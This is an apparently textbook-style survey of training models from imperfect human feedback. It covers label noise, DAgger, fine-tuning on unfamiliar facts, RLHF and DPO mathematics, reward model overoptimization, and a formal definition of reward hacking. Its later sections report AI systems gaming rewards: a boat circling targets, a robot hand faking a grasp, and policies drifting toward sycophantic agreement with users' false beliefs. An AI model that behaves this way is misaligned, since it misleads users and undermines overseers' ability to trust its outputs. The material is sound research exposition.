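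Voting is often an inefficient use of labels for training data. With three labels per item and an error rate of 2.8% after voting, designers need about 1.12 times as many items as with perfect labels, and so about 3.4 times as many labels. If they collected one label per item and accepted 10% errors, they would need only about 1.6 times as many labels. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares the two strategies more generally and finds that they need about the same number of labels, with voting slightly worse. Voting makes more sense when items are scarce, or when designers are building a test set and need each answer to be right.

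### Errors that labellers share

Now suppose that 5% of the photographs show unusually pale wolves, and that labellers mislabel 60% of them as dogs but label everything else correctly. Only 3% of the labels are wrong. However, "dog" is the most common label for a pale wolf, so the model's most probable answer will be wrong for all of them. The model's error rate will therefore be 5%, which is higher than the labellers'.

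More data from the same labellers only increases the model's confidence that pale wolves are dogs. A test set from those labellers would not reveal the problem, because most of its pale wolves would also be labelled as dogs. The designers would need answers from another source, such as the independent tests of labellers described earlier.

Diochnos gives an example in which an attacker who can change slightly more than 5% of the labels can make a classifier wrong about at least 10% of cases. The classifiers in the example must give one answer to each group of similar inputs, so the attacker picks groups that make up 10% of the data and changes just over half of the labels in each. If the same number of wrong labels were scattered at random, the best classifier would stay the same. Honest labellers who share a misconception can produce the same pattern of wrong labels as the attacker.

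Label errors can be harmless even when they are spread unevenly. Labellers might be wrong about 2% of easy photographs and 35% of blurry ones, and with enough data the most common label would still be right for both. With two categories, labellers need to be right more often than wrong on each kind of item that the model can distinguish. They can be 97% accurate on average and still fail this condition, as with the pale wolves.

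The same limit applies to voting. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate falls only to the probability of a situation in which the voters are more likely to be wrong than right. It also gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of *n* is worth, if *g* measures how strongly their votes are correlated:

effective number of voters = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *g*)

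If *g* is 0.2, then 15 labellers are worth about four independent ones, and a crowd of any size is worth at most five.

Language models used as labellers often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote included weaker models, which could explain some of that difference. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often missed a right answer that some model had given.

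Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where language models stood in for voters, Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Five runs represented the worst-served group no more accurately than one run did.

Discussion can also make errors less independent. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared AI agents' votes before and after they debated a question. Debate improved accuracy only a little, and its most consistent effect was to increase agreement on wrong answers. People may behave differently, but it seems sensible to record labellers' individual answers before they talk to each other.

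### Small mistakes in a long task

A demonstration is a series of situations, each labeled with what the expert did. A model that learns to drive from demonstrations receives a view of the road and predicts how the expert would steer. Unlike a model that sorts photographs, it affects its own later inputs. If it steers slightly too far left, the next view comes from a position the expert was never in, so no demonstration shows how to recover.

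*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how much worse than the expert a model trained on demonstrations can do. If the model makes a mistake in a share *ε* of the situations that the expert gets into, then over a task with *T* steps its total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*² × *ε*, where the loss at each step is at most 1. The gap can grow with the square of *T* because a longer task gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil more of the steps that follow.

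Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake, then gets every later step wrong. On average, it gets about 0.5 steps wrong in a 10-step task and about 2 in a 20-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of errors. In a 100-step task it gets about 37 steps wrong, compared with one if its mistakes did not affect later steps.

To fix this, Ross and colleagues had the expert label the situations that the model itself reaches. They called the method DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

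1. The expert does the task, and the model trains on those demonstrations.
2. The model does the task, sometimes with the expert taking over for a share of the steps.
3. The expert labels every situation that came up with the action they would have taken.
4. The designers add these labels to all the earlier data and train the model again.

After several rounds, Ross and colleagues keep the version that does best in validation. They tested this method on a racing game with a human expert and on *Super Mario Bros.* with a planning program as the expert, and it outperformed earlier methods on both.

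DAgger can reduce the extra cost to roughly *u* × *T* × *ε*, which grows in proportion to the length of the task. Here *u* is the most a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. A good driver can steer a car that is drifting off the road back into its lane within seconds, so *u* is small. If the expert cannot recover either, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying.

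DAgger therefore requires more knowledge from an overseer than ordinary demonstrations do. An overseer can demonstrate a task very well by never getting into trouble, but to label the situations a model gets into, they must also know how to recover from trouble, including kinds they would never cause themselves. For example, a chess teacher who has memorised an opening can demonstrate it perfectly and still not know what to play after a pupil's strange fourth move.

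The problem also arises when a language model writes, because it chooses each word based on the words it has already written. *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (2020) adapts DAgger to this case, with a teacher model as the expert. Theorists have continued to study how much the length of a task matters, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives guarantees for a version of DAgger that uses the logarithmic loss.

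### Demonstrations that the model cannot follow

Training can go wrong when the overseer makes mistakes or covers too few situations, but also when the overseer understands the task better than the model does.

In Christiano's 2016 example, a robot has to build a tower of blocks. The expert stacks the blocks quickly, and the tower stays up 99% of the time. The robot is clumsier, so if it stacks at that speed, the tower always falls. It should stack slowly, but the expert never demonstrates that. A robot trained to match the demonstrations will probably stack quickly and fail, because a fast failure at least resembles the 1% of demonstrations in which the expert's tower falls.

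Training fails in this story even though the expert knows better than the robot in every relevant respect. Christiano considered having the expert "dumb down" the demonstrations, but noted that this can be harder than doing the task, because the expert has to understand what the robot can and can't do. Christiano also proposed training a second model to tell the expert's behaviour from the robot's, and using it to help the expert act more like the robot, but it was not at all clear that this would work.

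Language models have a version of this problem with facts. Designers first train them on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune them on a much smaller set of example answers. A knowledgeable labeller will write answers containing facts that the model does not know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model trains on correct answers of this kind.

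They first tested what Google's PaLM 2-S model already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of example questions, and each time took its most probable answer and 16 random samples. If none of these answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked when it had learned most of the known facts and only a few of the unknown ones, and then fell as it learned the rest. In the most extreme case, a copy trained only on unknown facts until it had memorised them all correctly answered 55.8% of the test questions whose answers the original model had known best. A copy trained for equally long on facts the original model knew well correctly answered 98.4% of them.

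Stopping training early avoided most of the damage. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped at the best point, the copy trained on unknown facts still scored 95.6% on those questions. Removing unknown facts from the data also helped. But the remaining data should include facts the model only sometimes gets right, because a model trained on those scored 43.6% overall, compared with 40.5% for one trained on facts it knew perfectly.

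One explanation is that these demonstrations teach the model to guess. The model can't work out the right answer to an unfamiliar question, but it can lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with multiple-choice questions. In one training dataset, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model trained on the second dataset moved towards splitting its answers between B and C.

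They then replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know". The less familiar a test question was, the more often the resulting model gave that answer. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels to questions at random, familiarity did not affect how often the model gave it. Designers therefore need to know which questions are unfamiliar to the model, and they can't learn this from the right answers alone.

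But guessing does not fully explain why models get worse at facts they used to get right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the decline in a smaller model, whose accuracy on facts it had reliably got right fell by about 15 percentage points. They then trained the model on made-up facts about which country a place is in. Some of the places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If the model were only learning to guess, both kinds should have lowered its accuracy by similar amounts. After a million new facts, the realistic names had lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes by no more than 4.

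Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents similarly. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model more likely to say that Milan is there too. This explanation seems convincing for forgotten facts, but it does not contradict Kang and colleagues, who studied questions the model could never answer. Demonstrations beyond a model's knowledge can plausibly do both kinds of harm.

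The interference has a fairly good remedy. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model briefly on facts it knew, saved a copy, and added a penalty whenever later training moved the model's answers away from the copy's. This cut the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all of the new facts. Replaying old facts during training works less well. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that it only partly solved the problem.

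Another remedy is to rewrite the demonstrations, which is close to the dumbing down that Christiano thought would be difficult. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model to split 3,468 answers written by volunteers and crowd workers into separate claims, and to write five questions about each factual claim. The model they planned to train answered each question twice. If that model could not recall a claim consistently, the stronger model cut the claim from the answer, or replaced the whole answer with a refusal if too little was left.

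They then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia:

| | Original demonstrations | Rewritten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that Wikipedia supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Number of supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |

By these percentages, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. That is a large improvement, but the model also stated only half as many supported facts and refused to write about half of the people. This tradeoff would be good for a medical reference, but perhaps not for a brainstorming tool whose users check everything.

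This mismatch can also arise when the teacher is another model. Developers often fine-tune small models on the outputs of larger ones, and *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) investigates whether the mismatch is one reason the small models make up facts more often.

### Doing better than the teachers

Zhang and colleagues used chess to test whether a model that learns to predict its teachers can outperform them. They trained separate models on games from Lichess, a free chess website, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included only the moves and results, not the rules or the players' ratings.

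The theory first predicts that imitation alone will not let a model outscore its best teacher on average if it picks moves at random, in proportion to the probabilities it learned. Its expected score is then the average of its teachers' scores. But designers can lower a setting called the temperature to make the model favour its most probable moves. At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always plays the most probable move, which works like a majority vote among its teachers.

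The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 at a temperature near zero. The improvement came mostly from a few positions in each game. A weak player may play sensibly for 20 moves and then lose the queen, but different players blunder in different places, so the most common move is often a decent one.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. A vote among players can remove a blunder that one player makes, but not a plan that everyone at that level misunderstands. They found that stronger players' moves varied less, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. They could measure this only in common positions, which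 leaves out most of the middle of the game.

When questions have more possible answers, a model can learn the right ones even from very poor teachers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts about a fictional world and were wrong about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts gave the right answer to each question, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common. If those 80 had all given the same wrong answer, the model would have learned that answer instead.

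Abreu and colleagues point out that people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions. A model may still learn the right answer if experts write about the subject more than other people do. For example, if most people misunderstand a point of tax law but tax lawyers write nearly everything about it, the most common answer in the data will be the lawyers'. This would not help a designer who sends each question to a random labeller, because the lawyers would answer no more tax questions than anyone else. A model can also combine what different teachers know. If one knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, the model could answer a question that neither of them could.

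In all of these cases the model outperforms every teacher, so supervised learning does not require each labeller to know better than the model, only that the right answer be the most common one in the data for each kind of question. Some researchers deliberately train strong models on labels from weaker supervisors, which a later section covers.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) tests a method that estimates each demonstrator's skill from their demonstrations, which could help designers rely more on the best demonstrators. When skill ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were off by less than 0.004. When all the demonstrators were poor, with skill between 0.05 and 0.15, the estimates were typically off by about 0.1, which is as large as the skill itself. The method also misclassified many bad demonstrations as good, although a second stage of training corrected most of these errors.

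## Training on human judgments of the model's outputs

In RLHF, the model supplies the answers and labellers say which ones are better, whereas in supervised learning the labellers supply the answers themselves. In 2026, Coyne still described RLHF as the dominant way to train language models on people's preferences.

Two OpenAI projects set the pattern. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used much the same method to make InstructGPT. Both teams started with a model that they had already fine-tuned on written examples, and then took three steps:

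1. Sample several outputs for each prompt and ask labellers which are better.
2. Train a reward model to predict the labellers' choices.
3. Train the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from where it started.

Each step assumes something different about the labellers.

### Collecting comparisons

The first step assumes that labellers can tell which of two outputs is better. Stiennon and colleagues had people read a post and choose between two summaries of it, and published 64,832 of these comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine outputs at a time. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 comparisons, so labellers read less for each comparison.

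Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors who labelled the answers had to infer what each customer wanted, and skip the prompt if that was very unclear. When an answer couldn't be both helpful and harmless, OpenAI put helpfulness first in the training data, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what it really cared about. A labeller who followed both sets of instructions might therefore prefer an answer when labelling training data and mark the same answer down in the evaluation.

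Both teams measured how often people made the same choice, which would be 50% of the time if they chose at random. In the summary project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. For InstructGPT, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues called these rates quite high. *HREF* (2024) reported average agreement of 67.0% among graduates who had passed a screening test, on a different mix of tasks.

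If labellers split in the same proportion on every pair of outputs, 73% agreement between them would mean that about 84% chose the same output. That leaves plenty of signal to learn from, whether or not the majority was right.

### Why judging looked easier than doing

Researchers expected comparisons to need less skill than demonstrations, and the classic example is the simulated backflip described earlier. Christiano and colleagues made the 900 comparisons themselves. They only had to see whether the robot had turned over and landed upright, and didn't need to know how hard each joint should push.

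Leike and colleagues attribute this difference to credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a result. People have to solve that problem to demonstrate a task, but they can leave it to the learning algorithm when they only judge the result. Judging is also quick, taking Christiano and colleagues' contractors three to five seconds per comparison. People also found it easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

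The backflip is a favourable case, though, because everything that matters about it is visible in a short clip. A labeller comparing two legal memos can see which one is better organised, but would have to look up the cases they cite to check that the memos describe them correctly. Whether checking is generally easier than producing is a harder question, which a later section discusses.

### From choices to scores

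The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each output a score, *r*, and assumes that:

P(labeller prefers *A* to *B*) = exp(*r*(*A*)) / (exp(*r*(*A*)) + exp(*r*(*B*)))

Only the difference between the two scores matters:

| How much higher *A* scores than *B* | Chance that the labeller prefers *A* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
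| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 99% |

Chess ratings work in the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

The reward model learns the scores from the comparisons. Its loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)))))

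If the chosen output scores 2 higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the labeller's order, whether or not the labeller was right.

Bradley–Terry allows for labellers' mistakes and uses them to estimate how far apart two outputs are in quality. If labellers split 62 to 38 on one pair and 88 to 12 on another, the formula assigns the second pair a larger difference in quality. If they always chose the same output from each pair, their choices would show the order of the outputs but not the distances between them.

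But the mistakes must be random, and must become rare as the gap in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues doubted the second condition because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so they assumed a 10% chance that any given choice was random. The formula also gives each output a single score. If half of the labellers like long answers and the other half like short ones, the reward model will score long and short answers the same, as if no labeller cared about length.

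Reward models trained this way predict people's choices about as well as other people do. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers outside the training groups, compared with 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in them.

Reward models also make mistakes that their labellers don't. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model had learned to favour length more than people do. They asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, a separate group of people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time.

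### Training the policy

In the third step, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an output to the starting policy's probability for the same output, averaged over the outputs that the policy produces. The result is 0 if nothing has changed, and about 0.69 if the policy now always gives an answer that it used to give half of the time. Designers choose β, and a smaller β lets the policy move further to increase reward.

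Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing into one kind of output and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model learned from. The second purpose matters because this step assumes that the reward model correctly extends the labellers' judgments to outputs that no labeller has seen.

The best possible policy has a simple form:

best policy's probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / *Z*

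*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can see why this policy is best by solving the formula for the reward and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes β × log *Z* − β × KL(policy, best policy). The first term is fixed and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when the two policies are equal. Real training only approximates the best policy, but the formula shows the direction in which training pushes the model.

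### Training without a reward model

The same formula allows designers to skip the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that any policy can be read as the best policy for some reward, namely:

reward = β × log(policy's probability / starting probability) + β × log *Z*

*Z* is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore puts this expression into the reward-model loss above and adjusts the policy to reduce that loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO worked at least as well as the older method on summaries, dialogue and controlling the sentiment of text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

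DPO makes training simpler but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it requires as much of labellers as before. Rafailov and colleagues motivate preference training with the example of a misconception that half of people believe. They write that a model should know about the misconception but shouldn't state it as true half of the time, as a model that imitates people might. Comparisons can fix this if the labellers know better. If the labellers come from the same population, half of them will prefer the answer that contains the misconception.

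### How training magnifies a systematic error

Suppose each output has a true value, *v*, but labellers judge it as if its value were *v* + *b*, where *b* is their systematic error, or bias, for that output. With enough comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, the reward will be *v* + *b*, plus a constant that makes no difference. The best policy's probability for the output is then:

starting probability × exp(*v* / β) × exp(*b* / β) / *Z*

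Value and bias enter this formula in the same way, so training optimizes the policy equally for both. As in the pale wolves example, collecting more data from the same labellers doesn't help.

Take a question with two possible answers. One is correct but plain, with a value of 1 and no bias. The other is wrong but persuasive, with a value of 0 and a bias of 1.5. The wrong answer scores 0.5 higher, so labellers prefer it 62% of the time. If the starting policy gives each answer half of the time, the best policies for different values of β look like this:

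| | Wrong answers | Average true value | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| β = 1 | 62% | 0.38 | 1.31 |
| β = 0.5 | 73% | 0.27 | 1.37 |
| β = 0.25 | 88% | 0.12 | 1.44 |
| β = 0.1 | 99% | 0.01 | 1.50 |

When β is 1, the policy gives the wrong answer exactly as often as labellers prefer it. When β is smaller, the policy gives the wrong answer more often than labellers prefer it, and their slight preference for that answer can make the policy almost certain to give it. This happens because the penalty is small compared with the gain in reward. Moving from an even split to always giving the wrong answer raises the average reward by 0.25. The penalty for this move is only 0.07 at β = 0.1, but it would be 0.35 at β = 0.5, so there the policy stops short of always giving the wrong answer.

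Designers see only the last column, which improves throughout. Checking agreement between labellers wouldn't help much either. Two people who each prefer the wrong answer 62% of the time will agree with each other 53% of the time, which is about what designers would expect if the two answers were almost equally good.

The same arithmetic makes RLHF useful. If labellers preferred the *correct* answer 62% of the time, training at β = 0.1 would make the policy right 99% of the time. Training greatly amplifies the labellers' preference, whether it is right or wrong, much as a low temperature made the chess models play their most common moves even more often.

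The damage also depends on where the policy starts. A policy that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time before training will give it 23% of the time after training at β = 0.5 and 94% at β = 0.1. For a policy that starts at 1%, these figures are about 3% and 60%. A model that rarely gives the wrong answer before training therefore stays mostly right after light training on biased judgments (β = 0.5), but not after strong training (β = 0.1).

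Bias does less harm when it is smaller than the difference in value. If the persuasive answer had a bias of 0.8, labellers would still choose it 45% of the time, but training at β = 0.1 would reduce it to 12% of answers. When two outputs are equally good, however, any bias decides between them. Labellers who slightly prefer confident language will therefore get a model that sounds confident wherever they see no harm in it, including where it does harm they can't see.

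### A measured case: agreeing with the user

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) apply this reasoning to sycophancy, here meaning agreeing with a user's false belief. They prove that the best policy agrees more often than the starting policy exactly when the average of exp(reward / β) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones.

Researchers tested how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a nudge, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

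They then had a model answer each question *N* times and kept the answer with the highest score. A larger *N* produced more sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less on the others. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias for or against agreement predicts the effect of stronger optimisation, although answers written on request may differ from what a model would say unprompted.

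The evidence that labellers caused the leaning is less direct. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Labellers might do this because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are an important reason, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, but Shapira and colleagues don't test this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the same account of how bias gets into the reward but examines a different source, changes in the rater's state.

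Average scores can also hide a problem that appears only under strong optimisation. Suppose all correcting answers score 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 2, so agreeing answers average 0.2. If the model initially agrees half the time, training at β = 1 reduces agreement to 38%. Training at β = 0.1 optimises more strongly and raises agreement to more than 99.9%, because the policy concentrates on the agreeing answers that score 2. A designer who tried β = 1 first would reasonably conclude that training was reducing sycophancy.

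Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Applying the penalty requires a person or another model to recognise which beliefs are false. If the labellers had been able to do that reliably, there would have been less bias to correct.

### Optimising the reward model too hard

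So far the reward model has matched its labellers perfectly. In practice it has errors of its own, like the preference for long summaries, so there are really three parts to the reward:

reward = true value + labellers' bias + reward model's error

Training also pushes the policy toward the third part. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with ones written by people. As the penalty weakened, the summaries got better and then worse. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

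Measuring this carefully with people would take a huge number of judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs by always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against one of these smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the outputs had really improved.

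They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-*n*, which means sampling *n* outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. They measured how far each method had moved by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* × (*a* − *c* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (*a* − *c* × log *d*)

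The constants *a* and *c* depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, *a* describes how fast the outputs improve at first, and *c* describes how soon the improvement runs out. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a* / (2*c*), where it equals *a*² / (4*c*). Halving *c* would double both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs. Larger reward models had a smaller *c*, so designers could optimise against them for longer before quality fell.

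Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

Random error in the reward model can't fully explain these curves. If its error is independent of the true value and both follow bell curves, the share of each extra point of reward that is real is:

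variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, half of every extra point of reward is real improvement, so the policy improves more slowly than its reward suggests but never gets worse. The gold score did fall, however, and Gao and colleagues attribute this mostly to outputs that differ from anything in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers might be better across all the examples the reward model learned from, so it gives high scores to answers that are far too long.

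Gao and colleagues also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance. It had the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

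The experiment's main limitation is that the gold model both provides the labels and defines the truth, so the labels are unbiased by construction. The experiment measures how far a reward model departs from its labeller, but it can't measure labellers' own errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to only appear to grasp a ball. With human labellers, quality could start falling before the labellers noticed anything wrong.

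### What later work confirmed and revised

The rise and fall in quality also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. As they let the models move further away, the summaries improved and then got worse. With the weakest penalties, the best results came after training on only a quarter of the data. Correcting for length did not solve the problem.

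Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these results well, but so did a simple quadratic in *d*, which has the same form as their best-of-*n* curve. The curve's shape seems well supported, but its exact formula seems less certain. The judge was GPT-4, so this study too leaves out errors that human labellers make.

The smallest policy, with 1 billion parameters, started to get worse almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, was much less prone to this. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, by contrast, the size of the reward model mattered but the size of the policy hardly did. The results probably differ because a DPO policy is also its own reward model.

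Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat training as choosing among possible responses whose true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and prove that the average gain over the starting policy can't exceed:

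*s* × √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

*K* is the KL divergence that the designers allow, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. While *K* is below log(1 + 2*pM*), the limit grows with the square root of *K*, which matches the early rise in the 2022 curves. Once *K* passes that value, moving the model further from its starting point can't raise the limit, because the comparisons contain no more information to exploit.

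The logarithm makes extra comparisons surprisingly weak. If every response is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score each reward model could achieve closely followed the square root of log *M*. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, but both fitted far better than a gain proportional to *M* or its square root. The trend held when they added Bradley–Terry noise that changed about a third of the labels, as we would expect if random errors mainly increase the amount of data needed for learning. They used no human labels, and picked or reweighted existing outputs instead of training a policy, so the rule still needs to be tested under realistic conditions.

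Collecting new comparisons during training is a more promising way to delay the fall than collecting more at the start. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, their program for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. Having people compare its newer behaviour throughout training prevented this. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add *c* × *d* × log *k* to the gold score, if the constants stay the same across rounds.

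New comparisons correct the reward model's error, because labellers see the outputs it has been overrating, but they don't correct the labellers' own bias. People who prefer the persuasive wrong answer 62% of the time in the first round will do so again in the tenth, and by then the policy will be producing more answers of that kind.

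## Tests and scoring rules written in advance

Designers can also write the scoring rule before training starts and have a program or another model apply it, so people don't have to judge each output. This removes labellers' mistakes, and each judgment takes little effort. But designers then have to foresee every way a model could score well without doing the task, and the model may find ways they would never have thought of.

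The rule may be a formula for reward, an automatic check of each answer, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a grading model applies. Each form requires different knowledge:

| Form | What designers must know | What nobody has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Everything that matters about the result, how much it matters and how to measure it | How to act |
| Answer key | The right answer to every question | How to work it out |
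| Tests for a program | What the program should do on inputs that would expose its mistakes | How to write the program |
| Proof checker | What the formal statement means | How to prove it |
| Rubric | What a good answer contains and what would spoil it | How to write one |

### Reward functions

A reward function assigns points to events. A designer might give a delivery robot 10 points for each parcel it delivers and take away 50 for each collision. The robot can learn its own route, so the designer doesn't need to know a good one. But with these numbers, the robot gains from a collision whenever the collision saves enough time to deliver six more parcels. It also earns the same 10 points if it delivers a parcel by throwing it over the fence.

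The classic case is the boat-racing program described earlier, which circled a group of targets instead of finishing the race. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, but OpenAI reported that it scored 20% higher on average than human players. OpenAI suggested training on human demonstrations as one remedy, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

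Reward hacking means raising the written reward while lowering the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this is possible. If *J* is the total reward that a policy earns on average, they call a written reward hackable when there are two policies, A and B, such that:

*J*written(A) < *J*written(B) and *J*true(A) > *J*true(B)

A written reward is unhackable if no behavior scores higher than another while producing worse results. Otherwise, training can raise the model's score while making its results worse.

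Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The numbers below give the value of cleaning each room, in that order:

| True values | Written rewards | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | A higher score never goes with a lower value |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone scores more than the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
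| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom score more than the kitchen, but are worth less |

A designer can therefore sometimes leave out a room, or ignore small differences between rooms, and still have a safe rule. This stops working if the robot can act at random. In the first row, a robot that always cleans the attic and kitchen scores 1 and does work worth 2. A robot that always cleans the attic, and also cleans the bedroom one day in ten, scores 1.1 and does work worth 1.1. Switching from the first behaviour to the second raises the score but nearly halves the value of the work.

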